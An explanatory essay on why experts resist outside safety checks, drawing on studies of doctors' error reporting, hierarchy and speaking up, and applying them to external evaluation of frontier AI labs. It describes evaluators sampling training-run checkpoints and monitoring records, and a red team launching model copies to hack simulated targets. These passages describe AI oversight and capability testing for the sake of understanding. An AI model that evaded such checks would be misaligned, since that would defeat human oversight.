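# Professional cultures and external safety oversight in AI labs

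## What does it mean to oversee the safety of expert work from outside?

External safety oversight means that people who do not answer to an organisation or group of experts check how safely it does its work. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have had such oversight for decades. Doctors, engineers and scientists have often resisted it and sometimes accepted it. In 2026, the companies that train the most capable AI models were negotiating the terms on which outsiders would oversee them.

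Checks on experts can take very different forms. Before a surgeon makes the first cut, a nurse asks the team to stop and go through a checklist to confirm the patient, the operation and the side of the body, even though the surgeon may have done the operation several hundred times. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let METR, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that score well.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms. METR may sample copies of the model saved during the run, read records of what the model did in training and in tests, and go through the company's own monitoring records. It sets its own priorities, but only within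 that one run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

The nurse is a colleague, and the pause lasts a minute or two. METR's staff answer to another organisation, and part of their task is to find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. In both cases, the expert's assurance is no longer enough to establish that the work is safe.

### What makes an occupation a profession

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist who studied doctors, defined a profession in 1970 as an occupation so dominant in its field that it gains "control over the determination of the substance of its own work" (quoted in Wolinsky 1988, *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*). Long training, licences, a code of ethics and a professional association help an occupation gain this control, and it can acquire most of them by its own efforts, but society has to grant it autonomy. Before that happens, the public must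 come to believe that the occupation is skilled and puts service first, though on Wolinsky's reading of Freidson the belief need not be true. American medicine gained its autonomy around 1910, after the Flexner report had documented how far medical practice lagged behind medical knowledge. Organised medicine promised to close that gap and got a near-monopoly over health care in exchange.

Professional autonomy has to be granted, and being left alone through neglect does not count. Cab drivers and lighthouse keepers also work without much interference, but only because nobody is interested enough in their work to interfere. The grant is also not permanent. Donaldson stresses in *Profession of Medicine*, a review of Freidson's book, that a profession's autonomy depends on the tolerance and protection of the state.

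Freidson argued that once nobody outside a profession can regulate it, the profession has to regulate itself and may go easy on its members. Worse, it may come to hold what he called a "self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability of its knowledge". He blamed this on the structure of the profession and did not think that medicine recruited worse people than other trades.

In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick describe professional control as an arrangement in which members of an occupation, rather than their employers or customers, define, perform and evaluate the work. Safety oversight mostly concerns evaluation. Professional autonomy is a trained expert group's freedom to decide how to do its work and who may judge it. *Physicians' professional autonomy and their organizational identification with their hospital* divides this autonomy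 into freedom in clinical decisions, freedom over earnings and workload, and influence on the organisation's decisions. Autonomy is a matter of degree, since a doctor can lose one of these and keep the others.

Andrew Abbott, another American sociologist, explained professions mainly through their competition over tasks. A profession's jurisdiction, in his account, is the set of tasks that others concede to it. Psychiatrists and social workers, for example, competed for the right to treat the mentally ill. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's view that abstract knowledge decides such contests. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, but only abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine its problems, defend them and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*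 (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) draws on Freidson and Abbott to distinguish authority, the right to define and solve a problem, from autonomy, the freedom to do so without interference.

On Abbott's view, an outside safety auditor competes with the experts being audited, because surgeons and AI researchers had thought it was their job to decide what counts as a safe operation or a safe training run. Abbott also noticed that professions gladly hand routine work down to assistants, so we might expect experts to give up safety paperwork quite easily but fight over how safety is defined.

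Most of this theory is based on British and American experience. Muzio and colleagues point out that the state controlled knowledge-based occupations much more closely in France, and that doctors in China are still in effect state functionaries. A doctor's dislike of inspection may therefore depend a good deal on where they trained.

### Rank inside the group

Autonomy concerns a group's relationship with outsiders, but people within the group also differ in rank. An authority gradient is a difference in rank that makes juniors reluctant to question seniors. Wachter (2005) illustrates this in *Low on the Totem Pole* with a medical student who came to watch heart surgery on a child. The student saw a team member insert a urinary catheter without the usual sterile preparation. He was surprised, but thought the procedure might be different for children and said nothing.

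The student kept quiet because he was unsure of his own knowledge and because he stood at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the two reasons are hard to separate. Wachter writes that status in a hospital comes from being *an* authority or being *in* authority, and the student was neither. The two don't always go together, since a nurse in intensive care often knows more about the unit than a senior physician but still ranks below the physician. So even in a profession wholly free of outside interference, many of the people best placed to notice a mistake may feel unable to mention it.

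### Four levels of checking

The simplest check on expert work is the expert's own judgement. A surgeon decides whether the anatomy looks right, and a researcher decides whether an odd result deserves a second look. A shared team procedure, such as a surgical checklist or a written rule that no model goes on sale before it has passed certain tests, means that one person no longer makes some of those decisions alone. In peer oversight, other practitioners of the same craft judge the work, as when a panel of doctors hears a complaint against a doctor. External oversight gives that job to people who do not answer to the group or organisation, such as a government inspector or an independent auditor.

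Peer and external oversight can overlap. METR's staff know how to probe a model in much the way OpenAI's own researchers do, so they are those researchers' peers even though they work for a different organization. Professions have traditionally treated people who share their craft as insiders. Muzio and colleagues describe professional workers as enjoying autonomy from external oversight "except by peer representatives". A company treats only its own staff as insiders, so a skilled evaluator from elsewhere is as much an outsider to it as a government inspector.

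Resistance to oversight at one level is weak evidence of resistance at the others, because each level burdens different people in different ways. Freidson made a similar point when critics argued that doctors were turning into ordinary employees. Freidson agreed that individual doctors were losing freedom and taking orders, but replied that the orders came from other doctors, so the profession as a whole had lost nothing. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who ignores a manager's protocol may accept a stricter one from a senior surgeon. A profession may even offer peer oversight to keep external oversight away, and medicine was expected to regulate itself in return for its autonomy. Conversely, a junior engineer who would never contradict the chief engineer in a meeting may be glad to talk to an inspector.

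### Who does safety work in an AI company

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Research staff do much of its safety work, and the group doing that work changes over time. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment (getting models to act as people intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of the rise came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work.

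There are also dedicated safety teams. *Mint*'s "The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios" described one of them, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, in December 2024. To test how well a model could hack, the team's head of cybersecurity testing launched a thousand copies of it with instructions to break into simulated targets. The team leader's job included working out when a model had become too dangerous to release.

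Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which set out what such teams test for and what happens if they find it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the committee could only make recommendations to management, which made the decisions.

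The board sits above management. When OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when making decisions about safety and security.

Other high-risk industries usually place a risk officer and an internal audit department between the safety teams and the board. Most AI companies have not written such roles into their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the documents, and a company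 may do more or less than it has written down.

Outside evaluators include private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with an American and a British government body that test models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes evaluations of what a model can do, evaluations that look for bad behaviour, and evaluations of the company's own safety procedures. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to internal systems, records and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six who would spend four months at OpenAI.

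The law so far plays a smaller part in AI than in medicine or aviation. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so the company writes much of the standard the state will judge it by.

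### Culture or commerce

Suppose an AI company restricts what an outside evaluator may see. One explanation is professional culture. People with long training learn from their seniors to believe that only they can judge their work, and they take a stranger's questions as an insult or a waste of time. The other is the employer's commercial interest. Outside checks cost money, delay products, create legal risk and may leak secrets, so a company would have reason to limit them even if none of its researchers minded.

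*Professionalism* (Freidson, 2001) describes three ways to organise work. Specialists control it in a pure profession, customers in a free market, and managers in a bureaucracy. Unlike a surgeon in private practice, who had no employer to blame, an AI researcher works under all three at once, as a specialist in a managed company that competes for customers.

If professional culture explains the resistance to outside oversight, that resistance should come from researchers, follow them from one employer to the next, and soften when the checker is a respected member of their field. If commercial interest explains it, the resistance should come from executives and lawyers, increase with competition, and depend little on the checker's skill. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a commercial worry, which does not depend on whether outsiders are competent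 to judge AI research. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Researchers and their employer can also disagree about how much access outsiders should have. Mowshowitz records that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired complained that the November terms gave the outside evaluators too little access. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with a simple cultural explanation in which researchers are the ones who resist outside scrutiny, although three dismissed safety specialists are not a representative sample of the company's staff.

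A researcher who doubts an outside evaluator's test may be defending the profession or the company's launch date, or may be right about the test, and in practice these explanations overlap. Muzio and colleagues note that employers also use the language of professionalism "from above", to win commitment and keep control, so a scientist who appeals to expert judgement may be making the company's argument. Professions also have money at stake, since control over earnings is part of what doctors mean by autonomy. And some objections to outside checks are correct. AI companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test.

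## Why do professionals resist safety rules and outside checks?

In the early 2000s the National Health Service (NHS) in England set up a scheme in which hospital staff would report errors, and managers would look for the causes and change how the hospital worked. By one estimate, something went wrong in the care of about one in ten inpatients, or 850,000 times a year. Many doctors did not want to take part, though few would disagree with the aim.

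The sociologist Justin Waring (2005), in *Beyond Blame*, interviewed 28 specialist physicians as part of a two-year case study and found several reasons why they were reluctant to report mistakes. One was the usual explanation, a "culture of blame" in which staff hide mistakes because they expect punishment. But the doctors also thought that errors were inevitable in medicine, so reporting them seemed pointless, and they disliked paperwork. They worried, too, that managers and other non-physicians would use the reports to regulate the quality of medical work. A promise never to punish anyone would not remove that last worry, because it is about who gets to judge doctors' work.

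### Knowledge and skill

The simplest objection to outside checks is that outsiders don't know enough. A manager who reads about a bad outcome may be unable to tell a mistake from a difficult case, and whoever wrote the hospital's guideline had never met the patient. McDonald, Waring and colleagues (2005), in *Rules and guidelines in clinical practice*, observed operating theatres and interviewed 14 consultant surgeons, 12 consultant anaesthetists and 15 nurses. The doctors rejected written rules but followed their profession's own unwritten rules about how a doctor ought to behave. Nurses working in the same theatres with the same patients took a different view of what guidelines contribute to safety. This suggests that the complexity of surgery doesn't fully explain the doctors' position, though nurses do different tasks, which may be easier to set out in writing.

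Rules can also threaten an expert's sense of who they are. Holtman (2011), in *Paradoxes of professionalism*, argues that professionalism rests on expertise and that expertise implies adaptation. If adapting to each case is what makes someone an expert, a rule that treats every case alike removes the part of the job that shows their skill. Sidney Dekker (2010), a safety researcher, suggested that medicine still carries a trace of the shaman, whose power was a personal gift that needed no checklist. This is historical speculation, but Waring's later research found something similar in ordinary hospital work, where clinicians put up with substandard conditions and invented ways around them. As Healthcare in Europe's *Working around the risk* reports, Waring concluded that they rarely filed reports "because coping was the mark of a professional", not because they were trying to conceal anything.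 A doctor who thinks this way may feel that reporting missing equipment means admitting they can't cope, so the hospital never learns that the equipment keeps going missing.

### Colleagues and blame

Freidson expected a profession that regulates itself to go easy on its members. *Medical error* (2001), an article on how doctors understand their mistakes, goes further and refers to "medical collusion concerning error". Every doctor will eventually make a mistake and want colleagues to be lenient, so each has a reason to be lenient now. The article recommends that medical schools teach teamwork, communication and ways of managing uncertainty to make errors easier for doctors to discuss.

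Incident-reporting figures fit this account but don't prove it. Outside anaesthesiology, nurses initiated 88% of the reports submitted to the Australian Incident Monitoring System between 1998 and 2002, and doctors initiated 2%. Doctors may have been shielding one another, but the gap could also exist because nurses outnumber doctors and spend more time on the ward, and because some doctors think of reporting as a nurse's job.

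Professionals can blame themselves for errors, as well as being blamed by a manager or a court. *On the prospects for a blame-free medical culture* argues that physicians see an error as a personal failing, and that this self-blame stops them from asking what else contributed. If so, a hospital that abolished every penalty would still get fewer error reports than it hoped for.

### How a profession absorbs a rule

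Professionals can also accept a rule and then change how it works in practice. *The social construction and control of medical errors* (Waring, 2004), a study of a single NHS hospital, found that where doctors took part in reporting, other doctors usually led the scheme locally. Medical departments also had their own ways of dealing with errors, which took precedence over the managers' central system, which barely reached medical work.

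Waring (2007), in *Adaptive regulation or governmentality*, called this pattern "adaptive regulation". Doctors adjust to a reform in ways that preserve their monopoly on regulating themselves and limit managers' influence. Waring also speculated that doctors might gradually adopt managers' way of thinking and monitor themselves so closely that nobody else would need to.

Adaptive regulation is easy to confuse with ceremonial compliance, in which people adopt a rule's formal procedures and paperwork without changing how they work. A surgical department that insists on running its own error meetings, and changes its practice afterwards, has kept control but may well have become safer. If it holds the meetings only to produce minutes, its patients gain nothing. An inspector who sees only the minutes will struggle to tell the two apart. Hospitals often answer to several regulators and accrediting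 bodies that each require documents, so the paperwork can become a separate job with little connection to what happens to patients.

Doctors can also adopt the language of safety. Reformers wanted them to look beyond the individual who made a mistake and consider the surrounding system. In *Doctors' thinking about the system as a threat to patient safety*, Waring (2007) found that specialists at a hospital in the English Midlands already readily blamed "the system". This protected their credibility and encouraged them to tolerate the system's faults instead of helping to correct them. In *Medical Dominance and the Governance of Quality*, ElChamaa (2026) examined how orthopaedic surgeons adapt strategically to a tool that measures adverse events and reports the results to them.

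### Soloists and team players

Much of this evidence comes from one researcher's interviews in English hospitals. A Swedish study offers a partial check, since different researchers conducted it in a different health system. Danielsson, Nilsen and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 physicians (11 interns, 11 residents and 6 consultants) at two hospitals for *The professional culture among physicians in Sweden*. They asked open questions, such as what happens when someone makes a mistake.

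The physicians felt that others expected them to be infallible and to take responsibility for patients' safety. They also felt that they should be both independent "soloists" and full members of a team. Many found it hard to be both, partly because physicians move around, while nurses stay in one unit and know its routines. One consultant said that a new physician might get half a day's introduction to a department, while a new nurse might get three to four weeks.

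The doctors were sceptical of management's policies, including those on safety. Because they put patients first, they felt free to decide how far to go along with managers' proposals, and they wanted good reasons first. One resident said that management's way of doing things was almost never the easiest, so busy staff took shortcuts. Some thought that incident reports focused on individuals' mistakes and did little to improve the hospital. Others complained that reporting took time away from patients, and one resident wondered whether any physician had even seen the reporting system.

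Some of these complaints sound like professional pride, and others like fair criticism of a badly run scheme. One consultant said staff resist checklists when nobody explains their purpose, but described the surgical checklist as simple and concise, with clear benefits.

The same independence made it harder for physicians to ask one another for help. Admitting that they didn't know something clashed with their image of a self-reliant doctor, and one resident was sure that expecting juniors to contact the on-call consultant as little as possible sometimes led to wrong decisions. A norm that shields doctors from managers may therefore also cut them off from the advice of more experienced doctors.

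Like the doctors Waring interviewed, some physicians in this study associated reporting with blame, and they also wanted to decide for themselves which incidents were worth reporting. The interviewees had volunteered after managers and heads of department invited them, and the study could not show whether the more sceptical physicians had worse safety records.

Such attitudes may have held back safety across the American health system, according to *Transforming healthcare*, an opinion piece by prominent safety reformers (Leape, Berwick and colleagues, 2009). Ten years earlier, a national report had estimated that medical errors killed 98,000 Americans a year and had called for a 50% cut in errors within five years, but progress had fallen far short. The reformers thought part of the reason might be a medical ethos, built into the hierarchies of hospitals and academic medicine, that discourages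 teamwork and openness and leaves it unclear who is accountable for safe care. Many physicians, they wrote, did not know how to be team players and regarded other health workers as assistants. They also criticised hospital leaders for timidity, and risk managers for coaching clinicians to limit what they told patients after an error.

### Five barriers to very safe care

In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) asked why medicine had not become as safe as flying. They compared health care with aviation, nuclear power, road transport and the chemical and food industries. They counted a feature of work as a barrier if every activity at or below a certain level of safety had it and no safer activity did. They concluded that most industries have similar safety tools, but the safest are more willing to give up traditions of performance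 and autonomy.

The first barrier is professionals' refusal to limit their performance. Climbers who have reached more than three Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres face a risk of death of more than 1 in 30, and Amalberti and colleagues put the most audacious surgery, such as complex repairs of children's hearts, in a similar range. These climbers and surgeons are usually very skilled, and the danger comes from working at the limit of their ability. Civil aviation doesn't allow this. Its rules ground a flight in a storm even when the pilot is capable of landing.

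The second is professional autonomy. Amalberti and colleagues use the example of road traffic, where drivers all have somewhere to go but must give way to one another to avoid crashes. Nuclear operators and airline pilots lost some of their independence as their industries became safer. Hospitals have begun to train staff in teamwork, but the team often includes only the people in the operating theatre. When an operation overruns, the surgeon and anaesthetist adjust, but the ward staff waiting for the patient may not know about the delay.

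To cross the third barrier, practitioners have to stop thinking of themselves as craftsmen and become "equivalent actors", who can replace one another without loss of safety. Airline passengers don't ask who the captain is or worry if the captain changes at the last minute. Patients feel much the same about their anaesthetist. But most can name their surgeon, and often chose that surgeon because they thought it would affect the result.

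Amalberti and colleagues connect this difference to safety. Among healthy patients, anaesthesia causes about one death per million procedures. The comparable figure for surgery is closer to 100 per million.

We shouldn't attribute the whole hundredfold gap to interchangeable staff, because the anaesthesia figure covers only healthy patients, while surgeons also operate on people who are already very ill. Routine anaesthesia may also be easier to standardise, which would help explain both its safety and the interchangeability of its practitioners. Amalberti and colleagues accept that interchangeability requires stable conditions, which non-emergency anaesthesia has and emergency surgery lacks. They also say that their argument depends on the ranking of activities by risk, not on the exact figures.

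The last two barriers appear once a system is fairly safe. Accidents become rarer but attract more lawsuits and publicity, and professionals protect themselves by imposing precautions on everyone else. The fourth barrier is the lack of a senior authority to weigh these precautions against their side effects. After many French patients caught HIV from donated blood in the 1980s, dozens of new controls made transfusion much safer, but donors became scarcer, doctors gave less blood, and severe anaemia returned. In Florida, hospital staff reported fewer adverse events after the state made hospitals' quality assurance data public.

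The fifth barrier is the accumulation of rules. European aviation regulators were producing more than 200 new policies, rules and guidance documents a year without ever withdrawing old ones, although the accident rate had not improved for years. Pilots responded by breaking more of the rules. At this stage, Amalberti and colleagues recommend removing unproductive regulations and giving clinicians more latitude.

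In their account, an industry has to restrict its experts' autonomy before it can become very safe, but less autonomy isn't always safer, and the industry may later have to relax some of the restrictions. They judged that health care had not yet mastered even the first barrier. They also thought medicine might have to divide in two. Fields such as blood transfusion and routine anaesthesia could aim to be as safe as an airline, while intensive care and much of surgery would continue to rely on individual judgement and accept more risk.

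### The case against more rules

Dekker and Leveson (2015), in *The systems approach to medicine*, object to the idea that making a system safer means standardising its work and reducing people's autonomy. They were replying to Philip Levitt, a retired neurosurgeon, who had argued in a newspaper that American hospitals relied on a systems approach that did not work. They explain that a system includes pay, time pressure, equipment and the quality of information as well as the people at work. Good design arranges these so that competent people can do their jobs well. Checklists can help, but giving people procedures to follow is a small part of that design. Airline pilots, for example, still decide, within limits, how and when to prepare the aircraft for landing.

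Nancy Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) describes a safety measure that takes no decisions away from nurses or doctors. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, and the patient may receive the wrong substance. A hospital could write a policy telling staff to be careful, or it could buy tubes for medication, oxygen and nutrition that don't fit one another. These tubes cost more, but they prevent the mistake.

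Levitt replied in *Challenging the systems approach* that in practice the approach is inseparable from checklists, protocols, rules and data collection. The two sides disagree partly because Dekker and Leveson describe what good safety engineering would do, while Levitt describes what hospitals had done in its name. A doctor who resists yet another protocol may not object to safety engineering, and may never have seen it practiced.

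Even on Dekker and Leveson's view, professionals lose some control. They approve of the way aviation treats competence as the system's responsibility, with regular checks, instead of trusting individual pilots to keep up their own skills. Leveson says that safety requires flexibility, but she also wants oversight of operations, and thinks overseers in health care get less complete and less rigorous feedback than those in other industries. Dekker and Leveson defend a good deal of professionals' autonomy over how to do their work, but very little over who may judge it. The doctors in Waring's interviews were worried about who would judge their work.

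Evidence from family medicine also complicates the argument for restricting autonomy. *Blame the Patient, Blame the Doctor or Blame the System* (Daker-White, Hays and colleagues, 2015) combined 48 interview, focus group and observation studies of safety in primary care. It concluded that clinical autonomy "could be seen to work for or against patient safety", depending on the circumstances. Some studies attributed errors to doctors who ignored protocols and preferred to "do their own thing". Others found that doctors had missed a diagnosis because they ignored a gut feeling, or recommended that doctors resist pressure from colleagues to abandon a first impression.

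Protocols had mixed effects too. Some errors occurred because there was no procedure, but procedures could also give staff a false sense of security, and new ones took time that staff needed for other work. At one practice, a system for sharing receptionists' prescription work added stages at which an error could happen. Daker-White and colleagues synthesised what people believed about safety and did not measure harm, and some of the studies described their methods poorly. The review is therefore better evidence that both kinds of failure occur than of how common either is.

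Some rules are bad. *Breaking the rules* describes staff who face several policies on the same subject and cannot tell which to follow. Hospitals often store their policies on an internal website, where staff need to know a document's name to find it and may not have a computer nearby. A nurse or surgeon can therefore break a rule without deciding to. Schemes to improve care can also create new hazards. According to *Does quality improvement improve quality*, many hospitals treat these schemes as "magic bullets" that will work anywhere, and develop them alone instead of sharing what they have learned. *Medicine, management, and modernisation* adds that policymakers defeat their own purpose when they respond to doctors' resistance by imposing more regulation from above.

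### Telling a justified objection from self-protection

Professionals may object to a particular rule or to anyone else checking their work, and it helps to know which. The Swedish consultant wanted checklists to have a clear purpose, which a hospital can provide. A doctor who would reject any report that a manager might read is defending doctors' authority to judge their own work, and redesigning the form will not help. Shortening a rule, explaining it and making it easy to find should reduce objections to the rule's quality but not to being judged.

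Working conditions also matter. Amalberti and colleagues suggest that a trauma surgeon has a stronger case for relying on individual judgement than an anaesthetist with a healthy patient and a planned operation. Professionals tend to describe all their work as if it were as hard as the hardest part, so how often unusual cases actually occur is worth checking.

The views of others who work under a rule can also help show whether doctors who object to it are just protecting their standing. *The role of professional communities in governing patient safety* (2013) looked at three managerial measures for medication safety in two English hospital organisations and found that doctors, nurses and pharmacists had different attitudes to them. Disagreement between professions is therefore normal and proves little. But if nurses and pharmacists also find a rule unworkable, even though it doesn't weaken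 their own standing, the doctors' complaints are probably not just about protecting theirs.

A group's motives are harder to interpret when it accepts a scheme only if its own members run it, as the doctors in Waring's hospital often did. They may have wanted to keep outsiders away, or they may have designed a better scheme because they understood the work. Even a self-interested objection can be correct. A surgeon who calls a checklist a waste of time may be worried about status and still be right. A hospital that lets a department run its own error reporting can ask what the department changed as a result and have an outsider check that the change was made.

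## How does rank stop people in hospitals from raising safety concerns?

A nurse who sees a surgeon about to make a mistake may have only a few seconds to say so. An error-reporting scheme won't help, because staff file reports afterwards. The nurse has to speak up, which means raising a safety concern with someone who has the power to act on it. In a hospital, that person usually outranks whoever raises the concern, and may also be the one making the mistake.

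Much of the research on this subject relies on asking staff what they think about questioning their seniors, which is easier than observing whether they do it. But people can sincerely approve of speaking up and still keep quiet.

### What staff say about questioning a senior

*Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared hospital staff with airline crews, using an existing airline questionnaire with a few words changed to suit hospitals. One statement in the airline version was that junior cockpit crew should not question their seniors' decisions. The hospital version had the same statement about juniors in the operating room. The hospital sample had 851 operating-theatre staff from 12 hospitals in the United States, Israel and three European countries, and 182 intensive care staff from one American teaching hospital. More than 30,000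 pilots had answered the aviation versions over 15 years, but the comparison left out those from Latin America and Asia, where there was no hospital data.

Among pilots, 97% rejected steep hierarchies, in which senior members of a team are not open to input from juniors. So did 94% of intensive care staff, but only 55% of consultant surgeons. (The 97% is from the paper's abstract. Its main text gives 94% for pilots too, which hardly affects the contrast.)

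The gap is large, but the surgeons' figure probably comes from only a few dozen people, since 45 consultant surgeons answered another question in the same survey. Sexton and colleagues called their hospital data preliminary. The intensive care figure also combines doctors with nurses, who have more to gain from a flat hierarchy. Still, that figure gives some reason to doubt that medical work in general requires deference.

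Senior staff may sincerely believe that anyone can speak up, even when trainees don't feel able to. Asked about teamwork with consultant surgeons, 64% of the surgeons themselves rated it highly, compared with 28% of surgical nurses and 10% of trainee anaesthetists. In intensive care, 77% of doctors reported good teamwork with nurses, but only 40% of nurses said the same of doctors. MDDUS's *Axing the totem pole* cites a 2011 American study in which every senior surgeon thought that juniors could question their decisions, but only 55% of the juniors agreed.

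Approving of flat hierarchies also doesn't guarantee openness. Nearly all of the intensive care staff rejected steep hierarchies, but over half found it difficult to discuss mistakes. When asked why many errors go unacknowledged, 76% cited personal reputation and 71% cited the threat of malpractice suits.

Two 2026 papers used later versions of the same questionnaire. *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety in Operating Rooms* (Tlili, Aouicha and colleagues, 2026) tested a French translation on 303 staff at two public hospitals in Tunisia. Of these staff, 94.8% agreed that senior staff should encourage questions from juniors where appropriate. Yet 45.2% also agreed that juniors should not question senior staff's decisions, and only 30.4% disagreed.

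These answers are more consistent than they look. Asking a surgeon why they are using a particular clamp is a way to learn, but asking whether it is the right clamp challenges their decision. Other answers suggest that many staff make an exception for danger. 61% agreed that team members should question senior staff only when the safety of the operation is at stake, and 80% said that they would speak up about a problem with a patient's care regardless of who might be affected. Someone with all these views would wait to speak up until they were fairly sure that the patient was at risk, and the medical student in Wachter's story, who was not sure, said nothing.

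*The role of communication in the operating theatre* (Belanger, Fitzgerald and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) surveyed 74 trainee anaesthetists in Ireland. About 91% rejected the statement that juniors should not question seniors' decisions, and none agreed with it. But 68% had at least some concern about asking a senior to take corrective action, and only 60% said they would speak up about a problem regardless of who might be affected. The trainees filled in the questionnaire at the end of a compulsory workshop on communication skills, which may have made them more likely to reject deference in their answers.

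The surveys sampled different kinds of staff, so these figures don't establish that Irish trainees are bolder than Tunisian staff, or that doctors have become less deferential since 2000. Nurses made up 63% of the Tunisian sample, the Irish respondents were all junior doctors in one specialty, and the 55% in the older study refers to senior surgeons. The French translators also replaced "junior" with "novice", and people may find it more reasonable for a novice to defer. The comparison is also mixed, since the Irish trainees were far more likely to reject deference but the Tunisian staff were more likely to say that they would speak up.

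Even a promise to speak up is only a prediction about oneself, usually made at a desk with no surgeon in the room.

### How staff challenge one another at the bedside

For *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* (Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues, 2017), two researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 English intensive care units, and the team interviewed 98 staff. The work was part of a study of a national programme to reduce bloodstream infections. The researchers often saw staff correct one another in minor ways, usually so politely that an outsider might miss it.

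Many of the challenges came just before a mistake. When a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) picked up part of a patient's central line without wiping it with antiseptic, the nurse immediately said, "I'll get you a wipe for that". She made no accusation, so the registrar could treat the lapse as an oversight. In another unit, a member of staff asked a consultant whether he wanted the adrenalin turned on. He confidently said yes, and then learned that it was off.

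Polite challenges are also easy to dismiss. A nurse held out a sterile gown to a consultant who had come over to watch a registrar insert a line. He refused it, so she left it on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind, but he never put it on. In another unit, a nurse told a registrar before a procedure that she wasn't sure the patient needed a central line. The registrar ignored her and tried to insert one, but the insertion was difficult and failed. Both nurses had spoken up, so a survey that measured only that would have counted both cases as successes.

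Staff were blunter when a patient was in immediate danger. One consultant anaesthetist told a registrar, who ranked lower, to stop, and the registrar had pierced an artery. But a nurse who spoke sharply to a junior doctor about to touch a patient without gloves apologised almost at once.

Senior doctors could also give severe reprimands, but they gave them almost exclusively to junior doctors. When nurses' own reminders failed, they sometimes relied on a doctor's authority. Staff on one unit had repeatedly reminded a doctor to wash his hands, but he didn't do it until a senior nurse told the medical director. The next day, she said, the doctor "virtually stripped off and showered". Another senior nurse had tried speaking privately to certain surgeons and then embarrassed them in front of their trainees, which worked.

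These nurses were senior and confident. Tarrant and colleagues found that long-serving nurses had considerable influence, especially over doctors who were not yet consultants, so a person's authority on a unit depended on experience as well as profession. In some hospitals, though, it was unthinkable for a nurse to challenge a doctor.

People sometimes chose not to challenge a colleague at all. An infection control nurse who was collecting data saw doctors wearing watches against the rules and decided not to mention it. She said she didn't want the unit to think she was policing it, because she needed staff to welcome her and use her data. She held back more because she was a visitor who depended on the unit's goodwill than because of rank.

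Staff can also fix a mistake without confronting the person who made it. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety* (Machen, Jani and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 42 articles and found hierarchy to be one of four recurring influences. In one American study it included, pharmacists intervened to correct doctors' medication errors, but there were no examples of them telling the doctor about the error. This protects the patient, but the doctor may repeat the mistake.

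Senior doctors can also use their rank to enforce unsafe practice. A junior doctor told the researchers that he had inserted central lines wearing only gloves, because his consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else. In another unit, a registrar followed good practice by asking for a surgical cap, and two consultants teased him about his "lucky hat". Encouraging staff to correct one another will not help much where the most senior people push others towards unsafe practice.

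Tarrant and colleagues concluded that informal correction generally kept practice safe, and that communication training or formal reporting alone was too simple a remedy. Their method probably favours the first conclusion. Observers can record a nurse's worry only if the nurse voices it, and these observers were not clinicians and spent only a few days in each unit. Intensive care also has far more staff per patient than an ordinary ward, so someone is more likely to be watching.

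### Status and psychological safety

Nurses could challenge doctors more easily in some of the English units than in others, although all the units had doctors and nurses of much the same ranks. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, tried to explain such differences in terms of psychological safety. People have psychological safety when fear of disapproval, or of harm to their own position, doesn't stop them from speaking freely. A unit can have plenty of it and still be dangerous for patients.

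Researchers surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 American and Canadian intensive care units for newborns. Staff rated from one to seven how strongly they agreed with statements, including one that members of the unit could bring up problems and tough issues. Physicians felt safest speaking up, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists, who look after patients' breathing.

The correlations in the paper imply a gap of only about half a point on the seven-point scale between physicians and everyone else. The gap varied from unit to unit, and in some units people in different professions felt about equally safe.

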